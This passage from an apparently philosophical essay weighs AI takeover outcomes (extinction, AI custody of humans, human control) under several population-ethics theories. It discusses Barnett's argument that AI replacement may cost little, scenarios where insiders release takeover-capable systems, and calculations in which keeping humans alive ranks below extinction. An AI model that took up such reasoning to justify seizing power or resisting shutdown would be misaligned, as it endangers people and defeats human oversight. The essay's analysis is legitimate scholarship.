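The result depends on where c lies relative to the welfare of later lives. Leaving aside the survivors' remaining years, the share is

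10⁻¹⁴ × (60 − c) ÷ (80 − c)

which is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at c = 0 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ at c = 30. For most of the range below 60, a critical-level view is hard to tell apart from the total view in this comparison. Between 60 and 80 custody is worse than extinction, and above 80 extinction is the best outcome of the three.

The main objection is again sadism, which is severe here. With c at 70, a hundred trillion people in torment at welfare −100 subtract 1.7 × 10¹⁶, about a sixth of what ordinary custody subtracts. The theory therefore ranks a future of only torment above one in which a hundred times as many people have lives well worth living. Bossert and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a critical-level view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion only if c is zero, in which case it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

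A defender can lower c from 70, which is very demanding in the shared case because it implies that the average life so far, with a welfare of 40, made the world worse. But lowering c brings back something like the conclusion the theory was meant to avoid, because an enormous population just above c is still better than a smaller, flourishing one. Parfit notes that this weaker conclusion would be much less repugnant if, as the philosopher John Broome supposes, lives just above the critical level are "reasonably good". The defender therefore wants c to be high enough that those lives are decent and low enough that most actual lives are above it, and the range of values that meets both conditions may be narrow. Rozas (2024), in *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante*, argues that critical-level views that sum welfare in this way also fail to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which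 the better population contains many people with terrible lives and a vast number whose lives are only just good enough.

### Critical ranges

A single cut-off is hard to believe in. If c is 60, adding a life at 61 makes the world better and adding one at 59 makes it worse, though the people living those lives might hardly notice the difference. Critical-range views replace the cut-off with an interval. One outcome is better than another only if it has the higher critical-level sum for every c in the interval. If the ranking depends on c, the outcomes are incomparable. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under some plausible conditions, the set of critical levels has to be an interval.

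If the range runs from 0 to 70, custody is better than extinction when c is 0 and worse when c is 70, so the two are incomparable. The human-controlled future is better than both for every c in the range, because its later lives are at 80. No single number can be the recovered share. If the range stopped at 50, custody would be better than extinction, and if it reached 90, no two of the three outcomes could be ranked.

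Incomparable outcomes are not equally good. If custody and extinction were equally good, raising the welfare of every later life in custody from 60 to 61 would make custody better than extinction. On the range from 0 to 70, the two remain incomparable after that increase, because custody is still worse than extinction for any c above 61.

This indecision can arise even when custody has benefits that nobody doubts. The 8 billion people alive at the takeover would gain 320 billion years of life from custody, and if no one were born afterwards, custody would be better on every value of c. Once 10¹⁶ later lives at 60 are added, custody is no longer better on every value of c. Someone who thinks of good lives as neutral additions will find it odd that they can cancel the case for sparing 8 billion people. A supporter might reply that the difficulty is real, because nobody knows how to weigh a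 billion years of life under permanent control against no life at all. That reply seems better for lives that are barely worth living than for lives at 60.

Parfit describes another version, the Neutral Critical View, on which lives within the range have no intrinsic value. Custody is then better than extinction only by the value of the survivors' remaining years. If each later life in the human-controlled future counts for the 10 units by which it exceeds the range, the share is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. This is far below the total view's figure, although both theories rank the three outcomes in the same order.

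The range also softens the sadism objection. A hundred trillion tormented people no longer count as better than ordinary custody, because they rank below it when c is 0. But they don't count as worse overall either, though most people would say they plainly are.

### Large background populations

The average view's share of one half assumes that the average covers only human lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, ask what happens when it also covers a large background population, meaning lives whose existence and welfare are the same whichever option is chosen. This population includes animals that lived long ago and any aliens too far away for humans to affect.

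Their main result follows from a short calculation. Suppose the background contains Z lives with an average welfare of z, and an option adds m lives. The average then changes by

[(w₁ − z) + (w₂ − z) + … + (wₘ − z)] ÷ (Z + m)

The numerator is a critical-level sum with c set at z. When Z is much larger than any population the options could add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines how they compare. The average view therefore agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average, provided the background is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view. The views agree both on which outcome is better and on how much better it is, so the result applies to the recovered share.

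To estimate the size of the background population, Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that one in ten dies each year. Both figures are deliberately low. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, these figures give 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Most small animals die young, so the average welfare of these lives is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative.

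The table below shows how adding these populations, with an average welfare of zero, to the shared case changes the average view's verdict. The last row is hypothetical.

| Background added to the human past | Lives | Share on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Past mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan | 10¹³ | 0.75 |
| Past mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a person | 10¹⁶ | 0.375 |
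| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.011 |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Distant civilisations | 10³³ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A modest background population makes custody compare better, because it lowers extinction's average from 40 to nearly zero and barely changes the averages of the other two outcomes. A background larger than the custodial population makes custody compare worse, because 10¹⁶ human lives can no longer change the average much. The average view gives the same answer as the total view only when the background is much larger than even the 10³⁰ lives of the human-controlled future.

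Tarsney and Thomas give a numerical example of how the background population affects the case for reducing the risk of a catastrophe that cuts off the future. They assume a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at welfare 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ at welfare 2, and an even chance of catastrophe. With no background population, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth a sacrifice of about two billionths of a unit of welfare per person now alive. This rises to about four millionths with 10¹³ background lives, and to about 0.02, or 2% of each person's welfare, with 10²⁰. The corresponding critical-level view gives almost exactly the same value as this last figure.

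The largest possible background populations are civilisations elsewhere in the universe, but nobody knows whether they exist or how their members live. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond human influence. If such civilisations were numerous enough and their members' welfare averaged 70, the average view would behave like a critical-level view with c at 70, and custody would be worse than extinction.

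An averagist could try to keep the background population small by leaving out animals or giving them less weight. But weighting mammals by brain cells and lifespan still leaves 10¹³ of them, a thousand times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas add that any unequal weighting seems to conflict with giving everyone's interests equal consideration. In the shared case, the defence still succeeds where it matters, because the share stays near one half or rises. Unless there are also very many aliens, the argument doesn't affect an averagist who gives animals little or no weight.

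Another defence is to average only over lives that present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that an axiology is meant to identify what makes the whole world better, and that ignoring the past makes people with identical values work against each other. In their example (with names added here), Ann must create either one person at welfare 0 who dies before Bob makes his choice, or one at −1 who lives after it. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that past life and creates the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, he creates the three at 5 to dilute the negative welfare, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both she and Bob would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

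Tarsney and Thomas also doubt that the restriction would shrink the background enough, since most choices hardly alter how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century. They estimate that population at 10¹² mammals or more. This reply is weak in the case of an AI takeover, which could destroy wild habitats across the planet, so the animals of the next century would not be part of the background.

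If the background population is large, the average view also loses much of its original appeal. If 10³³ background lives have welfare 0, adding 10³² people at welfare 1 raises the average more than adding 10³⁰ people at welfare 80. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion. They also describe a way to exploit averagists. If everyone in the Milky Way held the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy held the total view, the Andromedans could breed an enormous number of small animals with bland lives and send proof of it. The averagists would then have to act much as the total view recommends. Tarsney and Thomas do not treat this as a strong reason to reject the average view, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

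## Whether the AI's own minds count

The calculations so far have covered human lives and, in a few cases, animals and distant aliens, but not the AI systems that take over. If those systems have welfare, a total view that counts welfare regardless of species must include it, and a civilisation of AI systems spread across many stars could have a great deal of it. That civilisation would exist whether the systems killed humans or kept them in custody, so both outcomes might be much better than calculated so far.

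### Replacement and the asteroid

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, uses this point against the usual utilitarian case for slowing AI development. His argument has four steps:

1. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, along with all the value that later generations could have created.
2. AI systems that killed or disempowered everyone could still go on to build a civilisation that settles other stars.
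3. Impartial utilitarianism counts welfare, or satisfied preferences, no matter who has them, and gives humans no extra weight.
4. Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste therefore does not carry over directly from asteroids to AI. A takeover costs only the difference in value between a human civilisation and an AI one, and that difference could be small or could even favour the AI.

Barnett thinks human extinction would be a disaster for the people who died. But he compares what comes afterwards to ordinary generational replacement, in which everyone alive also dies and people with somewhat different values take their place. He suspects that anyone who finds replacement by AI incomparably worse cares about the human species as a category, not just the welfare of its members. He accepts that evidence that AI minds would lack welfare, or would suffer, could support a utilitarian case for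 delay, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely offer such evidence.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons why human extinction would be an enormous loss even if other species survived. Humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and no other species on Earth has a realistic prospect of settling space. Advanced AI systems would also have a realistic prospect of settling space, and they might have an unusually high capacity for well-being too. Greaves therefore holds that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new dominant beings are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences).

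The second step is less certain. Redwood Research concedes that AI systems might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change, though even a few that did could do so unless the others stopped them. AI systems could also expand without forming a civilisation. Some people who expect disaster from AI imagine a single system pursuing a fixed goal, with nothing resembling curiosity, friendship or pleasure.

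### Whether there would be any welfare

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen distinguishes being conscious, having a capacity for welfare, and having moral standing, which means mattering for one's own sake. An AI system might be conscious without having a capacity for welfare or moral standing, or perhaps have moral standing without being conscious.

Barnett thinks it likely that sophisticated AI systems will be conscious. Many people believe that both octopuses and humans are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may well have evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way as a brain. The octopus is good evidence that very different nervous systems can produce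 consciousness, but weaker evidence about software that engineers train to complete tasks, since octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to protect. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences might not require consciousness, but would then have to explain why an AI system's goals matter and a thermostat's setting does not.

The AI systems' own feelings may not determine how much welfare the future contains. Greaves points out that even a non-sentient AI could create large numbers of high-welfare beings of some other kind. Custody is a small example, since the systems could sustain 10¹⁶ good human lives even if they felt nothing.

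The amount of welfare may depend most on whether anyone is trying to produce it. Barnett's critics argue that computers devoted to running excellent lives would produce far more welfare than the same computers running factories whose workers happened to be conscious. If a tenth of the people in a human-controlled future wanted to create such lives, they might buy most of the computing power cheaply, because the rest would prefer things like land and status. AI systems with no interest in welfare would create it only as a by-product. Barnett replies that few humans are utilitarians and most spend their resources on themselves and their families. AI systems trained on human writing would absorb human moral concepts, and some might care about conscious experience. A huge population of modestly satisfied AI systems might also have more total welfare than a small population of very rich humans.

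A simple model shows how much depends on this overlap in values. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. If the holders of each set direct an equal share of resources, utilitarians direct a thousandth of the human future. If the AI systems hold a thousand sets drawn at random from the million, utilitarianism has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so on average utilitarian AI systems direct a millionth of the AI future. Human control is then a thousand times better by utilitarian standards. But if training on human writing gives each human set of values a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the AI systems, human control is only ten times better.

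The fact of a takeover is itself evidence about the systems' values. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson says he expects future AI systems on average to have good values by human standards, because developers reward them for being helpful, harmless and honest. A takeover would suggest that this training had failed. Davidson thinks the failure would lie mainly in the part meant to make systems cooperative and willing to accept correction, and that the part meant to give them good aims might have gone better. He is more worried that future systems will learn mostly from automated tasks such as software engineering, which reward drives like making constant progress and keeping code tidy. Systems with those drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to humans. (Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than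 a takeover by one person or a small group, which is a far lower standard than the human-controlled future used here.)

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Critics say that the equal worth of an AI civilisation is a strong claim that needs evidence. Barnett answers that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that it is sensible to suspend judgement. The critics have the better case when the human-controlled future is defined as one that goes well, because the AI civilisation is not defined that way. Barnett's position is stronger when the comparison is with the future that humans would actually create. In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that humanity will probably survive this century, but that its future will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible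 one. An AI civilisation could match that future much more easily than one defined as going well.

Uncertainty is also a reason to keep control. Suppose a human civilisation has a welfare of 1, and an AI civilisation is equally likely to have 0 or 2. The expected welfare of each is 1. But humans who kept control could find out how much welfare the AI civilisation would have before deciding whether to hand over. They would end up with 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 1.5. A takeover removes that choice. Barnett objects that the option is valuable only if humans would use it well. With a 10% chance that humans would hand over when they should, the average falls to 1.05. Barnett also objects that waiting is bad for people now alive.

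### Three cases on the total view

The human-controlled future in the shared case contains 8 × 10³¹ units of later welfare. The table compares outcomes if an AI civilisation contains none, one per cent or all of that amount, assuming that keeping humans alive does not reduce the civilisation's welfare. The middle columns give each takeover outcome's value as a fraction of the human-controlled future's value, excluding the past that all the outcomes share.

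| Welfare of the AI civilisation | Extinction | Custody | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One per cent of the human-controlled future | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Equal to the human-controlled future | 1 | 1 | undefined |

In all three cases custody is better than extinction by the same 6 × 10¹⁷ units, which is the welfare of the humans in it. That is too little to affect the middle columns once the AI civilisation has substantial welfare. Extinction and custody both lose almost all the value of the human-controlled future in the first case, 99% in the second and practically none in the third. If AI minds had a 70% chance of matching the human-controlled future and otherwise had no welfare, both outcomes would have 70% of its expected value. Barnett would add that AI minds might have greater welfare than humans. With a 70% chance of one and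 a half times the welfare, the AI civilisation would have 1.05 times the expected value of the human-controlled future.

Middling values like these also affect priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were dichotomous in value. A takeover that preserved a third or a half of the possible value would not fit that dichotomy, so making the AI systems' values slightly better could be worth a great deal even if the takeover still happened.

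The recovered share is undefined in the last row because extinction and the human-controlled future are equally good. Custody is the best of the three outcomes in that row, since it contains the whole AI civilisation plus 10¹⁶ human lives. No gamble between human control and extinction could be as good as guaranteed custody, so the share can't be read as a probability either.

Close to equality the share is defined but unstable. If the AI civilisation's welfare falls short of the human-controlled future's by a fraction e, the share is about

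7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ e

With a shortfall of one part in a million, extinction is 99.9999% as good as human control, but the share is only 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The share reaches 1 when the shortfall is about one part in 130 trillion, and halving that shortfall makes it 2. If the AI civilisation is better than the human-controlled future by one part in a million, the share is −7.5 × 10⁻⁹. Custody is still better than extinction in this case, and the share is negative because human control is now the worst outcome. In the earlier sections, a negative share meant that custody was worse than extinction.

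### The cost of keeping humans alive

The table is based on the assumption that custody takes nothing from the AI civilisation. By Redwood Research's estimates, custody would take well under a billionth of the AI systems' resources, or about a trillionth if humans were kept only as uploads. But on the total view, a billionth of a vast civilisation can be worth more than the lives of everyone in custody.

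If an AI civilisation's welfare is proportional to its resources, keeping humans in custody displaces AI welfare in proportion to the resources it uses. The humans in custody have 6 × 10¹⁷ units of welfare between them.

| Welfare of the AI civilisation | Displaced at a cost of one billionth | Displaced at a cost of one trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One per cent of the human-controlled future | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
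| Equal to the human-controlled future | 8 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

In the last two rows, custody displaces more welfare than it contains, so the total view ranks it below extinction. With equal welfare, if custody reduces the AI civilisation's welfare by one billionth, that loss is more than 130,000 times the welfare the humans enjoy. The difference between the two outcomes is at most a billionth of the AI civilisation's welfare, but the total view now favours killing 8 billion people to free a tiny amount of resources.

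The reversal depends on what share of the systems' resources custody uses. Nobody knows that share precisely, and "well under a billionth" is only an upper limit. If the AI civilisation has as much welfare as the human-controlled future, custody is better than extinction when it uses less than 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the resources. If the AI civilisation has one per cent of that welfare, the threshold is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³. Without custody, the systems might also have put the resources into something that contained no welfare, in which case custody displaces none.

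By the total view's standards, a custodial population of only 10¹⁶ people uses its resources very inefficiently. Those resources, a billionth of what the human-controlled future would have, would support 10²¹ people. If the AI systems allowed that many people in custody, those people would have a total of 6 × 10²² units of welfare, three quarters of what they displaced.

If the AI civilisation were full of suffering, diverting resources from it to keep humans alive would be a gain. Suppose its welfare were minus one per cent of the human-controlled future's. Using one billionth of its resources to keep humans would then prevent 8 × 10²⁰ units of misery, which would matter over a thousand times as much as the custodial lives themselves, and the share would rise to about 10⁻¹¹.

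### Utilitarianism at AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) criticizes utilitarianism for recommendations of this kind. (A post titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* credits the essay to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and urges effective altruists to have an answer to it.) The essay draws on an old thought experiment about a utility monster, a being that gets so much pleasure from each unit of resources that a utilitarian should give it everything. If AI systems could experience far more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, they would be real utility monsters.

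The essay mainly criticizes this theory's influence on people who build AI. It cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also describes how researchers at Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life of any kind originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans in particular. A future in which blissful AI systems replaced humanity would be a disaster only in terms of hx-risk. In the essay's central scenario, voters choose to limit the power of AI systems, but utilitarian employees release systems that could take control because they think human rule would sacrifice too much future welfare. The AI Frontiers essay calls this an insider threat and argues that the government should block it.

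A utilitarian's best reply is that utilitarianism gives strong reasons to prevent the takeovers people actually fear, because a misaligned system that seized power might create very little welfare. If the AI civilisation were worth 1% as much as the human-controlled future, allowing the takeover would lose 99% of the possible value. Even a utilitarian who expected AI minds to flourish could prefer to keep humans in control until someone had tested that expectation. People who hold other moral theories can accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and still think it wrong to kill people to reach a better one.

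AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, and acknowledges that Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise in which AI systems with enormous capacity for welfare get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The human share is at least 100,000 times what custody would require, and in the shared case it would support 10²⁶ human lives. The essay responds that nobody could guarantee such a division, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AI systems. This response has force if AI minds would have at least as much welfare as humans, and the displacement figures support it, but it is much weaker if they would have one per cent as much.

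The essay instead proposes Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely one is connected to them. If people gave AI minds a weight of one in a million and all humans full weight, the largest displacement in the table would shrink to 8 × 10¹⁶ units, and custody would again be better than extinction. But connectedness may not support those weights. Humans born half a billion years from now might be little more connected to present people than AI systems trained on those people's writing are. If both groups received the same tiny weight, the later humans would again count for less than the AI welfare they displaced, and the case for custody would rest on people alive at the takeover.

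### Losing humanity and losing humans

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the absence of later people, or of things that depend on them, is also bad in itself. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence is an improvement, though most supporters of these views would still condemn an AI system for killing everyone. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

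On an equivalence view, the AI civilisation has no bearing on how bad the killing would be. Nothing that later happened in space could compensate for 8 billion murders. By the same reasoning, custody's main advantage over extinction is that it spares those people, and its 10¹⁶ later lives add nothing. Torres accepts that nothing bad would have happened if an AI system used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity died out gradually over 120 years without coercion.

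The strongest objection is that this leaves out losses that many people recognise. Further-loss theorists mention unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, the presence of beings who can act for moral reasons, and human activities such as singing, joking and family celebrations. An AI civilisation could finish the science and might contain moral agents, but only custody would keep the human activities going. A further-loss theorist who values those activities can therefore think custody far better than extinction, even if the AI civilisation has as much welfare as any human future. Torres has some sympathy with further-loss views, and one can recognise such losses while agreeing that the deaths would be terrible.

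Torres also warns that people who agree about avoiding "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Bostrom has used "humanity" for intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and survived would not have caused the extinction of humanity in his sense. A defender of such definitions can reply that they identify what is worth preserving on an impartial view, and that they do not deny that the killing is a separate loss. Even so, a reader could easily miss the difference in meaning. The paper *‘Humanity’* takes up the same problem and proposes a definition based on what people value about humans and want to preserve.

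### AI systems that already exist

A person-affecting view that counts only those alive at the time of the choice leaves out nearly all the minds in an AI civilisation, because they do not exist yet. The systems already running at the takeover are harder to exclude. If such a system's life can go well or badly for it, the usual person-affecting reason for counting a human also applies to it, even if it helped to seize power. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers risk both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that matter morally, and that avoiding both would be extremely hard if they create systems that matter morally.

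Counting these systems hardly changes the gap between extinction and custody, since they survive in both. Custody is still better by the 320 billion years left to the people alive at the takeover, minus whatever the systems give up to keep those people alive. But the human-controlled future may look much worse, because humans might shut the systems down or restrict them. If a takeover gave existing AI systems 160 billion more units of welfare than they would have under human control, the human-controlled future would be only 160 billion units better than extinction. Custody would be 320 billion units better than extinction, so the share would be 320/160, or 2.

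AI systems might also live far longer than people. Suppose that after a takeover, a million existing systems would each gain one unit of welfare a year for a billion years, but that humans, if they kept control, would shut all the systems down. The systems would then gain 10¹⁵ units from a takeover, about 3,000 times the welfare left to the 8 billion humans, and human control would be by far the worst of the three outcomes.

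That result requires a way to count AI individuals and follow them through time. A thousand running copies of one program could be a thousand individuals or just one. A system that rewrote itself repeatedly for a billion years might not be the same individual that existed at the takeover, in which case its later welfare would belong to someone new. Necessitarianism, which counts everyone who will exist whichever option is chosen, would add only those later AI minds that human developers and the victorious AI systems would both create. There would probably be few of them, since the two groups would build different systems for different purposes.

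## Counting only people who already exist or will exist anyway

Nearly all the human lives in the shared case belong to people born after the takeover. A person-affecting view has to settle whether any of them count. Three views do this by counting some people in full and ignoring the rest. Leaving AI systems aside:

- Presentism counts only the people alive at the time of the choice.
- Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes.
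- Actualism counts everyone who really lives at some time, including people not yet born, but nobody who could have lived and never does.

Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism. David Heyd has argued for necessitarianism, and Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically. Actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three. But presentism is the easiest to apply, and published estimates of how much a catastrophe would harm people now alive come close to applying it.

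### Who counts in a takeover

Suppose, as Greaves does for simplicity, that an outcome's value is the total welfare of the people who count. Presentism then counts the 8 billion people alive at the takeover. Necessitarianism counts the same 8 billion, because it includes only people who exist in all three outcomes, and nobody born later exists in the extinction outcome. The two views differ when the takeover is some way off. If it were 30 years away, and today's choice did not affect who was born in the meantime, a child born ten years from now would count on necessitarianism but not on presentism.

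Under actualism, which people count depends on which outcome occurs. The table assumes that people born later in custody would not have been born under human control, since a takeover would change who has children with whom, and when. People who do not exist in an outcome add nothing to its value.

| What actually happens | Later people who count | Custody minus extinction | Human control minus extinction | Recovered share |
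|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | none | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Custody | 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | about 1.9 million |
| Human control | 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

Actualism implies that whichever of custody and human control happens is far better than the other. Greaves objects that whether one outcome is better than another should not depend on which one happens. The view is also useless to someone still choosing between them, because they would have to know their choice before they could evaluate it.

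Necessitarianism avoids this problem but has another. Adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose that 100 million children are already on the way at the takeover, and that the same children would be born in custody as under human control. Each would have a lifetime welfare of 60 in custody and 80 under human control, while each of the 8 billion people already alive would live a tenth of a year longer in custody. If custody and human control are the only options, the children exist either way and therefore count. In custody they lose 2 billion units and everyone else gains 0.8 billion, so human control is better. If extinction is a third option, the children would not exist on that option, so they no longer count. Custody is then better by 0.8 billion units, even if nobody would ever choose extinction.

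Some philosophers think this dependence on the option set may be a strength, because it offers a way around proofs that no theory can satisfy every plausible condition in population ethics. But it is awkward in the case of AI, where a company chooses whether to release a system and extinction is a possible result of that choice, not one of the options. A necessitarian has to say whether a child who will be born unless the release goes badly counts as someone who will exist whichever option the company takes. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that it is still an open question how to extend person-affecting views to risky choices.

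Thornley also describes comparativism, which ignores people who exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. On this view, the 100 million children count whenever custody is compared with human control, whatever other options are available. However, comparativism needs an additional rule for choosing among three or more options.

### The life-years at stake

Extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life, or 40 years for each of 8 billion people, and custody would preserve them. If these people would have the same 40 years under human control, custody avoids the whole loss, so the recovered share is 1. This holds under both presentism and necessitarianism.

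Gregory Lewis estimated in 2018 what it would cost to save such years, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. His estimate covers extinction from any cause, and it depends on these assumptions:

- The world has 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Extinction would therefore cost each of them 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total.
- The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, which makes it one in 10,000 in any year.
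- Spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a hundredth of itself, from 1% to 0.99% over the century.

Multiplying these figures gives about 250,000 life-years for each billion dollars, or roughly $4,000 per life-year. Lewis allows for uncertainty in the inputs and gets a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably higher than $4,000 because the cost per life-year is enormous in the few cases where the spending achieves very little. On these numbers, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than the best global health programmes but more cost-effective than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. If the risk were ten times as high and equally easy to reduce, each life-year would cost a tenth as much.

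Lewis warns that the model is crude. Different choices of probability distribution can change the result by a factor of about two, and the model counts only lost years, which matter less on some accounts of why death is bad. The figure also applies to a single year's spending. For a presentist today, the same billion dollars is worth less if spent ten years from now, because some of the people who count will have died by then, and those born since do not count. Necessitarians can count harms further in the future. On their view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer wrongs the people who would have been alive then anyway, even though it harms nobody whom a presentist counts.

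The estimate does not depend on who governs afterwards. If people live out their normal lifespans under AI custody, a project that made AI systems spare everyone would save as many life-years as one that prevented the takeover. A presentist with this baseline should therefore fund whichever project prevents more deaths per dollar.

### Longer lives and higher risks

The result changes if people now alive could live far longer than 40 more years. Bostrom raised this possibility in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, when discussing utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist or will exist. He argues that if none of the six billion people then alive would survive to enjoy life in a settled universe, extinction would take about 40 years from each of them. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not override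 everything else.

But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within people's lifetimes below about 1%. If later years are as valuable as earlier ones, a 1% chance of a billion years of life is worth ten million expected years. A utilitarian of this kind has to weigh safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives gain nothing from it.

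In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom uses a set of models to apply this view to the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence would not be safe for people now alive.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

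(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a year of life after a successful launch is also better than a year now, with quality q₁ compared with q₀, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (40 × q₀) ÷ (1,400 × q₁)

Doubling the quality of life raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the gain in years already makes up most of the value. Quality matters much more if superintelligence adds only 20 years. Someone who would live 40 more years without it and 60 with it should accept a risk of up to 33% if quality stays the same, or 67% if all 60 years are twice as good.

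Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom models this by making the value of T years proportional to T^0.74, a standard curve on which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. He takes the exponent from research on how people trade off length of life. He also tries discounting future welfare by 3% a year. The table applies these adjustments to the choice between launching now and never launching.

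| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Highest risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | 97% |
| 1,400 years, diminishing returns | 93% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice the quality, diminishing returns, 3% discount rate | 61% |
| 60 years, same quality | 33% |
| 60 years, diminishing returns | 26% |

Diminishing returns of this size make little difference to a gain of 1,360 years. The discount rate matters far more, because most of those years are centuries away.

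The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so most of the paper is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, it is best to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. After that, another year of waiting would lose more life to ordinary causes of death than the added safety would save. In more detailed models, it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, since researchers could learn most from studying the finished system.

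These results also depend on how long people would live without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's cases, mortality falls to the same low level before deployment, and the best pause becomes longer. He acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting decades, but does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. If ordinary medical progress doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the simple threshold would fall only to 94%. Adding a 3% discount rate would lower it to about 28%.

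### Custody in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's x is the probability that AI causes human extinction, which he calls P(doom). He says it could also represent the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. On either reading, a takeover that kills nobody does not add to P(doom), even if humans permanently lose control. Custody therefore counts as a success in the model, along with the human-controlled future.

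Bostrom draws the consequence himself. It is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be greater than 97%, and "plausibly as high as 100%". But that figure depends on how long the survivors live. Let M be the probability of a misaligned takeover, k the fraction of people who die in one, and L the average number of years left to the survivors. Launching then raises life expectancy when

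(1 − M) × 1,400 + M × (1 − k) × L > 40

Suppose a takeover is certain and kills a quarter of humanity. If the survivors live for 1,400 years in custody, life expectancy at launch is 1,050 years, and a presentist should prefer certain takeover to a world without superintelligence. If they live for only 40 years, life expectancy is 30 years and the launch is a mistake. The launch breaks even if survivors live for about 53 years. But even if they live for only 40, the launch is worth it by this measure as long as the probability of takeover, M, is below 99.3%, because the remaining 0.7% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs the years lost to the deaths.

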